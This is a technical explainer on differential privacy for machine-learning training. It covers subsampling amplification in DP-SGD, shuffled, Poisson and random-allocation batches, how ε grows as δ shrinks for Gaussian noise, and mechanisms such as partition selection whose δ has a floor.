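The main use of the theorem is in *DP-SGD*, the standard way to train a machine-learning model with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes each one's *gradient* (the change to the model's parameters that would most reduce its error on that example), and changes the parameters by the average gradient. DP-SGD also shortens any gradient longer than a fixed clipping limit to that limit, and adds normal noise to the sum of the batch's gradients. A person who contributes one example can then change the sum by at most the clipping limit, so each step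 is a Gaussian mechanism whose μ is the clipping limit divided by the noise's standard deviation.

The table below uses a step with μ = 1 and batches that each contain 1% of the data. Each row starts from one (ε, δ) pair on the curve of the unsampled step and applies the theorem to it.

| ε before | δ before | ε after | δ after | ε before ÷ ε after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 59 |
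| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻² | 0.062 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 32 |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.61 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 |
| 8 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.43 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.3 |

For a single Gaussian step, the theorem is exact, and the new pairs lie on the curve of the sampled step.

The last column compares guarantees with different values of δ. At a fixed δ, the gain is somewhat larger but shrinks in the same way. Without sampling, the step's ε would be 3.6, 5.0 and 6.7 at a δ of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, respectively. Sampling divides these ε values by about 58, 12 and 4.

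The reason is clearest if the formula is written as

e^ε′ = (1 − q) + q·e^ε.

When e^ε is far below 1/q, the second term is small and ε′ is close to q(e^ε − 1), a small fraction of ε. When e^ε is far above 1/q, the second term dominates and ε′ is close to ε − ln(1/q). Sampling then subtracts only a constant, 4.6 for q = 0.01 and 6.9 for q = 0.001. The transition happens around ε = ln(1/q).

Suppose an output is 2,981 times as likely if a person was in the batch as if they were not, which is a privacy loss of 8. Someone in the dataset has a 99% chance of being left out of the batch, so the output is 0.99 + 0.01 × 2,981, or about 31, times as likely if the person is in the dataset. This is still strong evidence that they are in it. With a smaller δ, ε must cover rarer and more revealing outputs, and uncertainty about who was in the batch matters less for those.

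### Dividing δ over a training run

Training takes many steps, each with its own share of δ. If the unsampled step satisfies (ε₀, δ₀), a sampled step has a δ of qδ₀, and adding up T steps gives

total δ ≈ T·q·δ₀.

T·q is the average number of batches that contain a given person, which equals the number of passes over the data. For ten passes over a million people, a total δ of 1/n = 10⁻⁶ requires δ₀ = 10⁻⁷. The batch size doesn't change this, because 1% batches take 1,000 steps that each add 10⁻⁹ to δ, and 0.1% batches take 10,000 steps that each add 10⁻¹⁰. Without amplification, 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁷ would add up to 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit.

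The calculation includes no δ for combining the ε's across steps. With μ = 1 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁷, ε₀ is about 5.35, and 1% sampling reduces it to 1.13 per step. Simply adding the ε's over a thousand steps gives a total of 1,130, which provides no meaningful protection. Better composition rules use an extra δ₂ to keep the total ε down, and the total δ becomes δ₂ + T·q·δ₀.

Even then the bound is looser than it needs to be. Steinke points out that this method counts unlikely outcomes twice, once when it converts each Gaussian step into an (ε₀, δ₀) pair and again when it combines the steps. Accountants, the software that computes the curve of a whole training run, avoid this by tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss and applying δ once, at the end. The formula T·q·δ₀ is still useful for seeing how small δ₀ must be at each step.

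### Matching the sample to the neighbours

The theorem also holds for samples of a fixed size m, with q = m/n, if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. Under the add-or-remove definition, the size of the dataset is itself private, and Balle and colleagues note that a mechanism cannot always draw m people without revealing that the dataset has at least that many.

The proof is a little longer when neighboring datasets differ by replacing one person's record. Each dataset then has its own version of that record, and a sample from either dataset can include it. Comparing two samples that include the different versions shows only that δ falls to qδ, while ε stays the same. To reduce ε, the proof must also compare a sample that includes the record with one that does not. In a fixed-size sample, another person's record takes its place, and the original guarantee covers that change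 only if it covers replacement.

Poisson sampling fits the add-or-remove definition because removing one person from a Poisson sample doesn't change who else is in it. Balle and colleagues call their bound for Poisson sampling with replaced records "quite cumbersome". A simpler way to handle replacement is to amplify first and then apply the group formula for two people, which turns (ε′, δ′) into (2ε′, (1 + e^ε′)·δ′). The pair (0.43, 4.7 × 10⁻⁷) becomes (0.86, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶).

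The analyst can also draw m records *with replacement*, so the same record may come up more than once. This barely affects ε′, but it can greatly increase the bound on δ. In 10,000 draws from a million people, a given person comes up twice with probability about one in 20,000. Balle and colleagues' bound multiplies that probability by the δ for two changed records. For Gaussian noise with μ = 1 at ε = 6, that δ is 0.01, compared with 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ for one changed record. Their bound on δ′ is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, up from about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ without replacement, and almost all of it comes from people drawn twice. The exact figure for Gaussian noise is lower than this bound.

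Two guarantees with the same q can also differ because the same noise gives less protection in one than in the other. When one person replaces another in a fixed-size batch, the sum loses one gradient and gains another, which may point the opposite way. The sum can then move by twice the clipping limit. This doubles μ from 1 to 2, which alone raises the unsampled δ at ε = 6 from 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.01.

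Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) show in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* that, over a training run with the same settings, ε can be about 1 with Poisson sampling but above 10 with fixed-size sampling. Some of the settings where this happens are realistic choices for DP-SGD.

The sampling probability q has to be the chance that the sample includes data from the protected unit, which may differ from the chance of drawing a particular training example. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from short windows cut out of longer series. If a hospital's series has 365 daily counts, and each window has 28 days of context and 7 days to forecast, there are 359 possible windows. A given day falls in up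 to 35 of them, so a random window contains that day with a probability of up to about 10%. An analyst who set q to 1/359 would greatly overstate the amplification.

### Keeping the sample secret

Sampling strengthens the guarantee only because an attacker is unsure who was in the sample. If the attacker learns that a person was in it, that person has only the original guarantee, so (0.43, 4.7 × 10⁻⁷) in the table above reverts to (4, 4.7 × 10⁻⁵). An opinion poll is a random sample of the population, but respondents know they took part and may tell others, so a pollster cannot count on amplification against every attacker.

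Each analysis also needs a fresh sample. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* recommends drawing a sample, publishing the result, discarding the sample and drawing another for the next analysis. This wastes little data, because fifty analyses that each use a new 10% sample will together use about 99.5% of the records. Each analysis still has the smaller ε′ and δ′. If all fifty used the same sample, the people in it would be exposed fifty times.

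The size of a batch must stay hidden too, because under Poisson sampling it depends on who is in the dataset. An organisation that trains a model on its own servers can easily hide it. This is harder when data stays on people's phones and a server combines their messages, because the server can count the messages. In *Counting on Dummies*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) have the phones also send a random number of blank messages, so that the server sees only a noisy count. In their experiments, this increases the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equals the standard deviation of the batch size. For 1% batches from a million people, that is about 100 blanks for an average batch of 10,000.

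### Shuffled batches with Poisson figures

Most training code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches instead of using Poisson sampling, so each example appears once per pass. Shuffling is faster and keeps batches the same size, but its privacy is difficult to analyze because one person's position depends on everyone else's. The original analysis of DP-SGD assumed Poisson sampling, and many developers shuffled their data while reporting the ε and δ that Poisson sampling would have given. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes this mismatch in state-of-the-art implementations.

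*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the true guarantee of shuffling can be much weaker than the reported one. Consider an unfavourable dataset in which the target's gradient is +1 and everyone else's is −1. Each batch has b people, so every batch sums to −b except the target's, which sums to −b + 2. If a blank record with a gradient of zero replaces the target's data, that batch sums to −b + 1. With little noise, an attacker can spot the unusual batch in both cases and only has to decide whether it is off by 2 or by 1. The amplification is lost because it depended on the attacker not knowing which batch to examine.

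Shuffling people into batches, instead of sampling them independently, can lose the whole benefit of random sampling. Suppose a million people are shuffled into 1,000 batches for one pass, and the noise has a standard deviation of half the clipping limit, so that μ = 2 for each batch. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the formulas of Chua and colleagues give ε = 11.0, the same as for a run that processes people in a fixed order known to the attacker. If each person instead joins one batch at random, independently of everyone else, ε is about 4.1. The difference of 6.9 is ln(1,000), the most that sampling at this rate can subtract from ε.

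The gap shrinks as the noise grows, and real gradients rarely line up as in this worst-case example. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so a developer who shuffles the data and reports Poisson figures may be claiming more privacy than the training run guarantees.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the result to several passes, whether the code reshuffles before each pass or keeps the first order. They also built a way to draw Poisson batches from datasets too large to fit in memory. For the same noise, models trained on shuffled and Poisson batches performed about equally well. With the noise set to meet the same small ε, models trained on shuffled batches did worse, even though the bounds used for shuffling were optimistic.

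### Random allocation

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes the other remedy. Each example still appears once per pass, as in shuffling, but its batch is chosen at random, independently of the other examples. The code barely changes from shuffling, except that batch sizes vary.

They prove that balls-and-bins sampling is never less private than shuffling, and that it has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling once ε is large enough. Neither balls-and-bins nor Poisson sampling is always more private, but they estimate that at practical settings balls-and-bins is as private as Poisson sampling or slightly more so. They also trained models to predict clicks and sales from two advertising datasets, the larger with about 46 million examples. Without noise, models trained with shuffling or balls-and-bins clearly outperformed those trained with Poisson sampling.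 At noise levels that give useful privacy, all three methods performed about equally well.

More recent work generalises the scheme to *random allocation*, in which each person's data enters k steps chosen at random from t. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that with Gaussian noise, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings with the same noise and average batch size. Its privacy is harder to compute because the attacker has to average over all the steps the person might have joined. This means the probability ratios add, whereas for separate releases the privacy losses add.

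*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) distinguishes two versions of random allocation over several passes. In the first, each person keeps the same position in every pass. In the second, each person's k steps are chosen at random from the whole run. Anyone who reports a guarantee for random allocation should state which version the code uses.

For many passes, the formulas for random allocation are still weaker than those for Poisson sampling. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) bounds how far a run of E passes with M batches each can be from perfect privacy. Its bound grows like E/√M, while the one for Poisson sampling grows like √(E/M). For ten passes of 1,000 batches, the two expressions equal 0.32 and 0.10, ignoring constants. The paper describes its multi-pass bound as loose, so the difference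 may come more from the proof than from the scheme.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves worst-case limits for shuffled DP-SGD and shows that they also hold for Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

### Batches with a maximum size

Poisson sampling and random allocation both produce batches of varying size, but much of the hardware used for training requires a fixed size. Developers therefore set a maximum, fill smaller batches with blank examples and randomly drop people from larger ones. Blank examples add nothing to the sum of the gradients, so they don't affect privacy. Dropping people weakens the guarantee because one person's presence can now push someone else out of the batch, and the sum can again change by twice the clipping limit.

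The simplest way to account for overflow is to increase δ. If a run with unlimited batches satisfies (ε, δ), and η is the chance that at least one batch overflows, the run with a maximum satisfies (ε, δ + e^ε · η). Suppose the target is ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and the developer allows overflow to contribute 1% of that δ. Then η can be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the whole run. For 1,000 batches that average 10,000 people from a dataset of a million, the maximum must be about 10,700, so nearly 7% of an average batch is blank.

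*Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) reduces this waste by counting the doubled change only in the cases where a batch overflows, weighted by their probability. Feldman and colleagues go further by adding a random number of the blank examples they use to hide batch sizes before cutting the batch to its maximum size. Once the noisy count is fixed, removing a person puts a blank in their place instead of another person, so the sum changes by at most one gradient even when the batch is full. In their experiments with Poisson sampling, the privacy loss is lower than with Ganesh's method for the same share of real examples in each batch. Their method also works for random allocation, for which they know of no other analysis of batches with a maximum size.

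## How much does ε rise when δ is made smaller?

For a fixed mechanism, a smaller δ requires a larger ε. How much larger depends on how quickly the probability of a privacy loss falls as the loss grows. With Gaussian noise it falls so fast that, in a typical case, dividing δ by a million raises ε by only about 50%.

### The Gaussian curve

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most x. For a Gaussian mechanism with parameter μ, the smallest valid δ at each ε is

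δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Balle and Wang (2018) proved in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that this is exact, so no analysis can certify a smaller δ for the same noise and ε.

Both terms concern outputs whose privacy loss exceeds ε, as in the general formula for δ. The first term is the probability of such an output when the person is in the data. The loss then has mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ, so it exceeds ε when it is more than ε/μ − μ/2 standard deviations above its mean. The second term is e^ε times the probability of such an output when the person is not in the data. The loss then has mean −μ²/2 and the same standard deviation, so it exceeds ε when it is more than ε/μ + μ/2 standard deviations above its mean.

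A headcount with noise of standard deviation 1 has μ = 1. At ε = 4.89, the first term is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, so δ, their difference, is about 10⁻⁶. The table gives more points on the same curve, which starts at δ = 0.38 for ε = 0.

| δ | ε for μ = 1 | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 | 80 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.89 | 130 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.78 | 320 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.55 | 700 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.24 | 1,400 |

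For a dataset of a million people, 1/n is 10⁻⁶ and 1/n² is 10⁻¹². Lowering δ from 1/n to 1/n² divides it by a million and multiplies ε by 1.48. Each further tenfold cut in δ adds less to ε. Going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ adds 0.51, while each tenfold cut between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹² adds about 0.35.

Whether a 50% rise in ε is moderate depends on whether one looks at ε itself or at e^ε, the bound on the probability ratio, which rises about tenfold here, from 130 to 1,400. With more noise (μ = 0.25), the same reduction in δ raises ε from 1.06 to 1.67 and e^ε only from 2.9 to 5.3. With less noise (μ = 4), ε rises by a smaller proportion but a larger amount, from 26.4 to 35.6, though both are weak guarantees.

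*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that a mechanism satisfying every pair on this curve also meets the Gaussian standard with parameter μ. μ therefore gives the same information as the whole curve, which is the argument for reporting it instead of ε.

### The square-root rule

The exact formula does not show at a glance why ε grows so slowly. A simpler bound does:

ε ≤ μ²/2 + μ·√(2 ln(1/δ)).

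The rule follows from the formula for the exact δ. Dropping the formula's second term is safe because doing so can only overstate δ. The remaining term is the probability that the loss exceeds ε, which is the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds t = (ε − μ²/2)/μ. For positive t, this chance is at most e^(−t²/2). Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to δ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ)), and solving for ε gives ε = μ²/2 + μ√(2 ln(1/δ)).

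The first part of the rule, μ²/2, is the average loss and does not depend on δ. The second part is proportional to the square root of log(1/δ). Changing δ from 1/n to 1/n² doubles the logarithm, so it multiplies the second part by √2, or about 1.41, for any n.

The rule somewhat overestimates ε. For μ = 1 it gives ε = 5.76 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 7.93 at δ = 10⁻¹², compared with the exact values of 4.89 and 7.24. Balle and Wang trace the excess to two sources. At δ = 10⁻⁶, using the exact normal probability instead of e^(−t²/2) lowers ε to 5.25, and restoring the second term lowers it to 4.89. Because the excess is larger at 10⁻⁶ than at 10⁻¹², the rule gives a rise of 38%, while the exact rise is 48%.

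The argument relies on the thin tail of the normal distribution. Canonne illustrates this in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* by supposing that we know only the average size of the loss. Markov's inequality then gives a bound in which ε grows tenfold each time δ shrinks tenfold. Making δ a million times smaller would therefore make ε a million times larger, a much greater increase than with Gaussian noise.

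### The same trade in NIST's draft guidance

Much official work with Gaussian noise uses *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, a variant whose single parameter, ρ, limits both the average loss and the thickness of its tail. For a Gaussian mechanism, ρ is μ²/2. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that NIST replaced with a final version in March 2025, gives an example with ρ = 0.1. This guarantee corresponds to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

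Both figures match the formula ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which is the square-root rule with μ²/2 written as ρ, so they are valid but not the smallest possible. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter conversion that holds for any mechanism with the given ρ but needs a numerical search. If the mechanism simply adds Gaussian noise, the exact curve with μ = √0.2 ≈ 0.447 gives even smaller values of ε.

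| δ | Draft guidance | Tighter conversion | Exact, for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.45 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 4.39 | 4.20 | 4.09 |

In the draft's figures, ε triples as δ falls by eighteen orders of magnitude. For Gaussian noise, the actual increase is about fivefold, because the simple rule overstates ε most when δ is large. Near and Darais use the example to warn that a large δ gives a misleadingly small ε, and the exact figures strengthen their warning. Someone who wanted a flattering number could truthfully report ε = 0.79 for this mechanism. Near and Darais recommend δ = 10⁻⁵ in most cases and ask that reports include ρ so that readers can calculate ε at another δ.

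### What a smaller δ costs in noise

So far the noise has stayed the same, and only the ε and δ used to describe it have changed. An organisation that has promised a particular ε has to add more noise to make δ smaller, and it then needs data from more people to keep the same accuracy.

Suppose the release is a single headcount. At ε = 1, lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the required standard deviation of the noise from 4.2 to 6.6, an increase of 55%. At ε = 8 it rises from 0.65 to 0.91, or 40%. If the published figure is instead the share of people with some condition, its noise is the noise in the count divided by the number of people, n, so at ε = 1 a dataset with 55% more people would have the same error from noise as before.

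Hardly anyone would notice the difference in noise for a single count. With a million people in the data, either amount changes the share by less than one part in 100,000.

The older textbook formula for Gaussian noise overstates how much noise is needed. It sets the standard deviation to √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, for a quantity that one person can change by at most 1, and it is valid only for ε below 1. With ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives a standard deviation of 5.3, when 4.2 is enough. In Balle and Wang's experiments, calibrating with the exact curve instead of the older formula reduced the variance by at least a third.

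There is also a limit to how much a larger δ can reduce the noise. Balle and Wang show that, for any δ below a ceiling that approaches 1/2 as ε grows, the standard deviation must be at least 1/√(2ε). This is because the loss is above its mean, μ²/2, half the time, so if the mean were above ε, the loss would exceed ε more than half the time. At ε = 8 the minimum is 0.25, well below the 0.65 that δ = 10⁻⁶ requires.

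### Many counts at once

The choice of δ matters much more when an organisation publishes many statistics about the same people. Suppose it asks a million people 1,000 yes-or-no questions and publishes the number of "yes" answers to each, with a total ε of 1.

One person can change each of the 1,000 counts by 1. Gaussian noise is scaled to the length of this change as a vector, which is √1,000, or about 32. The noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 134 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 207 at δ = 10⁻¹². Laplace noise gives a pure guarantee, with δ = 0, but it is scaled to the sum of the changes, which is 1,000, so its standard deviation on each count is about 1,414. Cutting δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² therefore takes 55% more noise, while reaching δ = 0 with Laplace noise takes about ten times as much noise as δ = 10⁻⁶.

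Laplace noise is smaller than Gaussian noise for up to 8 counts when δ = 10⁻⁶, and for up to 21 counts when δ = 10⁻¹². A single count at ε = 1 needs a standard deviation of 1.4 with Laplace noise, compared with 4.2 with Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁶. Near and Darais advise that the alternatives to a pure guarantee offer no significant improvement when an organisation releases only a few statistics.

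Could a better mechanism than Gaussian noise avoid the extra cost of a small δ? For many counts, Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that none can, apart from constant factors. They consider d yes-or-no questions about n people and a mechanism whose published shares are off by α on average. For ε up to a constant, and δ between an exponentially small value and one slightly below 1/n, the mechanism needs

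n of order at least √(d · ln(1/δ)) / (αε).

The simple method of adding noise to each answer achieves this bound, so the bound has the right form. The number of people needed grows with the square root of ln(1/δ), as ε does in the square-root rule. Reducing δ from 1/n to 1/n² takes roughly 1.4 times as many people.

The proof uses the answers from a mechanism with a very small δ to attack that mechanism. It relies on fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers first devised to trace pirated copies of digital content. With such a code, anyone who sees reasonably accurate answers to enough questions can identify at least one person in the data. For N people, this takes on the order of N²·ln(1/δ) questions.

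A mechanism with a tiny δ that works on n people can also be run on the records of only n/k people, with each record repeated k times. The shares of "yes" answers stay practically the same, so the mechanism's answers are still accurate. Each real person now counts as a group of k people. By the earlier group formula, a guarantee with ε = 1 still protects such groups as long as e^k·δ stays small, so k can be of order ln(1/δ). With n/k people, the code needs about (n/k)²·ln(1/δ) questions, which is then of order n²/ln(1/δ). If the survey had more questions than that, the attack would succeed and contradict the guarantee. So d can be at most of order n²/ln(1/δ), and rearranging gives the bound on n.

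A pure guarantee (δ = 0) needs n of order d/(αε), where d is the number of questions. The requirement for an (ε, δ) guarantee reaches that level when ln(1/δ) is of the same order as d, and for any smaller δ a pure guarantee needs no more data. Lowering δ therefore eventually stops raising the required n, but when d is large this happens only at extremely small δ, somewhere around e^−1,000 for 1,000 questions.

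### Three shapes of curve

How much ε rises as δ shrinks depends on the mechanism. The table compares Laplace noise scaled to a pure guarantee of ε = 1, Gaussian noise with μ = 1, and one step of the same Gaussian noise on a secret 1% sample. Each column gives the smallest valid ε for the δ on the left.

| δ | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise on a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.98 | 2.32 | 0 |
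| 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 3.80 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 5.78 | 0.84 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00 | 6.55 | 1.44 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.00 | 7.24 | 2.08 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

With Laplace noise calibrated to ε = 1, the privacy loss never exceeds 1. The curve is δ(ε) = 1 − e^((ε − 1)/2) for ε up to 1, and zero beyond that. Reducing δ from one in a million to zero raises ε by only two millionths, so there is no reason to report anything but the pure guarantee.

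δ never reaches zero in the Gaussian column, because Gaussian noise does not give pure differential privacy at any ε. Each time δ is cut by the same factor, ε rises, but by a smaller amount than before.

The sampled step has a much smaller ε than the unsampled one in every row, but its ε grows by a far larger factor as δ shrinks. Between δ = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻¹², it rises from 0.36 to 2.08, almost sixfold, while the unsampled step's ε rises by a factor of 1.48. Sampling helps much less against large losses, which matter more when δ is smaller. In absolute terms, the sampled step's ε rises by 1.7, less than the 2.4 for the unsampled step.

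A mechanism's use of Gaussian noise does not by itself imply that ε rises by half when δ goes from 1/n to 1/n². For some mechanisms, δ levels off at a positive value as ε grows, so no ε is large enough to reach a smaller δ.

### How many steps bring the Gaussian back

Although each step of DP-SGD uses sampling, a training run has thousands of steps, and the curve of ε against δ for the whole run looks much more like the Gaussian column than the sampled one.

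Privacy losses add up over the steps of a run. If there are many steps with small losses, the total is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves a version of the theorem for privacy guarantees, and *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) argues that it suits neural network training especially well, since training typically takes at least tens of thousands of steps.

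If the total loss is normal, its variance must be twice its mean. When e^(−loss) is averaged over the outputs on the dataset with the person, each output contributes its probability without the person, so the average is 1 when the same outputs are possible under both datasets. For a normal loss with mean m and variance v, the average is e^(v/2 − m), which equals 1 only if m = v/2. The loss of a Gaussian mechanism is also normal and has this property, with v = μ². A normal total loss therefore has the same curve as a Gaussian mechanism with μ = √v.

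In a single sampled step, a very small δ requires accounting for one extreme draw of noise. Over thousands of steps, the total loss becomes large mainly because many moderate losses add up in the same direction. Sampling multiplies moderate losses by about q, so it still helps when δ is very small.

*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) describes a 40-layer image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. It reached 81.4% test accuracy with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 9.7 percentage points above the previous best at that level of privacy. Batches averaged 16,384 images, so the sampling rate q was about 0.33. Gomez and colleagues reanalysed this run with noise of 9.4 times the clipping limit and 2,000 steps.

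Each step has μ = 1/9.4, or 0.106. The μ's of separate Gaussian releases combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 2,000 steps without sampling would have a total μ of √2,000/9.4 = 4.76. With sampling, each step's loss has a variance of about q²·(e^(1/9.4²) − 1), or 0.0012. The variances add up to 2.44 over 2,000 steps, and the square root of that gives a total μ of about 1.56. Sampling has therefore multiplied μ by almost exactly q.

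This is an approximation, and Gomez and colleagues caution that estimates from the limit theorem can be too optimistic. They instead computed the run's curve with an accountant and looked for the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never understates the privacy loss. They report μ = 1.57 in their text. One of their tables gives 1.3 for the same model, but that looks like a slip, because they also state that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate can find at most 61% of the people in the training data. This matches μ = 1.57, whereas μ = 1.3 would give 51%.

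Gomez and colleagues measure the fit by how far an attacker's error rates must shift to get from one curve to the other. For this run the shift is about 0.001. The fit always improves with more steps if the other settings stay the same, and it generally improves with more noise. As a rule of thumb, they expect a shift below 0.01 when the noise is at least twice the clipping limit and the run has at least 400 steps. A shift of 0.001 is small for an attacker's error rates but a hundred times larger than δ = 10⁻⁵, so this measure is of little use for judging the fit at the far end of the curve, where δ is tiny.

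If the Gaussian curve holds there too, μ = 1.57 gives an ε of about 7.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 10.8 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so ε rises by about 45% when δ is made 100,000 times smaller. The 7.4 is a little below the published ε of 8, probably because the original accounting was looser.

The same experiments can be used to estimate roughly how much accuracy is lost when δ is made smaller and ε stays at 8. In Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, (8, 10⁻⁵) corresponds to μ = 1.67 and (8, 10⁻⁹) to μ = 1.26, which takes about a third more noise over the same number of steps. The CIFAR-10 classifier reached 78.8% accuracy at (6, 10⁻⁵), where μ is 1.31, slightly less strict than 1.26. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ at ε = 8 would therefore have reduced this classifier's accuracy by roughly three percentage points.

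## When does a larger ε buy no reduction in δ?

A larger ε stops reducing δ when some outputs are possible with a person's data and impossible without it. Such an output has infinite privacy loss, so its full probability counts toward δ whatever ε is. The total probability of these outputs is the *floor* of the privacy-loss curve. Gaussian noise has no floor, because any value can come from either dataset. Some commonly used mechanisms do have one, and a single (ε, δ) pair is not enough to rule it out.

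### What follows from a single pair

Suppose a release comes with the pair (ε, δ) = (1, 10⁻⁶) and no description of the mechanism. A reader can derive guarantees with a smaller ε and a larger δ, but none with a smaller δ, even at ε = 1,000.

Allowing a larger ε in the guarantee does not reduce δ for a mechanism called *leaky randomised response*, which protects one person's "yes" or "no". With probability δ it publishes the true answer, marked as certain. Otherwise it gives an unmarked answer, which is true with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

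| Output | Probability if the truth is "yes" | Probability if the truth is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes", certain | δ | 0 |
| "yes" | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) |
| "no" | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) |
| "no", certain | 0 | δ |

To find the smallest valid δ′ at some other value ε′, multiply the last column by e^ε′, subtract it from the middle column, and add up the positive results. When ε′ is at most ε, the first two rows contribute:

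δ′ = δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − e^ε′)/(1 + e^ε).

When ε′ is larger than ε, only the first row contributes, and δ′ stays at δ. Since this mechanism satisfies the stated pair, no calculation from the pair alone can give a smaller δ.

The formula also bounds δ′ for every other mechanism with the same pair (ε, δ). The pair caps an attacker's true positive rate at a given false positive rate α, and δ′ is at most the largest gap between that cap and e^ε′ · α. The gap is largest where the two parts of the cap meet, at α = (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), and substituting this value gives the formula. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove the stronger result that, for any two neighbouring datasets, one can reproduce the output of any (ε, δ) mechanism by running leaky randomised response and processing its output. Huang and Canonne (2022) write out this decomposition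 in *Lemmas of Differential Privacy*.

Accepting a larger δ in exchange for a smaller ε is valid but rarely useful. Starting from (1, 10⁻⁶), the formula gives δ′ = 0.007 at ε′ = 0.99, and 0.29 at ε′ = 0.5. A reader who also knows that the mechanism adds just enough Gaussian noise to meet the pair can conclude that δ is only about 0.002 at ε = 0.5. That reader can also claim a smaller δ at a larger ε, such as δ = 10⁻¹² at an ε of about 1.6.

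### Publishing categories found in the data

The most common mechanism with a floor on δ publishes a list of categories found in the data. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an engineer counting the users of each device model. Adding noise to the counts is not enough, because a model that only one person owns appears in the table only when that person is in the data.

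When the possible categories are known in advance, the engineer can publish a noisy count for all of them, including the empty ones, and keep a pure guarantee. The categories aren't known in advance for search queries or free-text survey answers, so the usual method is to count the people in each category, add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and publish only the categories whose noisy count reaches a threshold T.

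Suppose each person contributes to one category and neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a person. If other people share the person's category, its count changes by one and the noise keeps the loss within ε. If nobody does, the category can appear only when the person is present. Its count is then 1, and the noise lifts it to the threshold with probability ½ · e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

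T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

At ε = 1, every hundredfold cut in δ raises the threshold by 4.6 people:

| δ | Threshold | Chance that a category of 20 people appears | Chance that a category of 30 people appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 14.1 | 99.9% | above 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.7 | 86% | above 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 23.3 | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.9 | 0.02% | 94% |

With the threshold at 14.1, the mechanism satisfies (1, 10⁻⁶)-differential privacy, and the smallest valid δ is still 10⁻⁶ at ε = 5 or ε = 100. Unlike with Gaussian noise, getting a smaller δ requires changing the mechanism. Raising the threshold to 27.9 lowers δ to 10⁻¹² but loses most categories with fewer than about 28 people. Keeping the threshold at 14.1 and reducing the noise gives the same δ but raises ε to 2.05.

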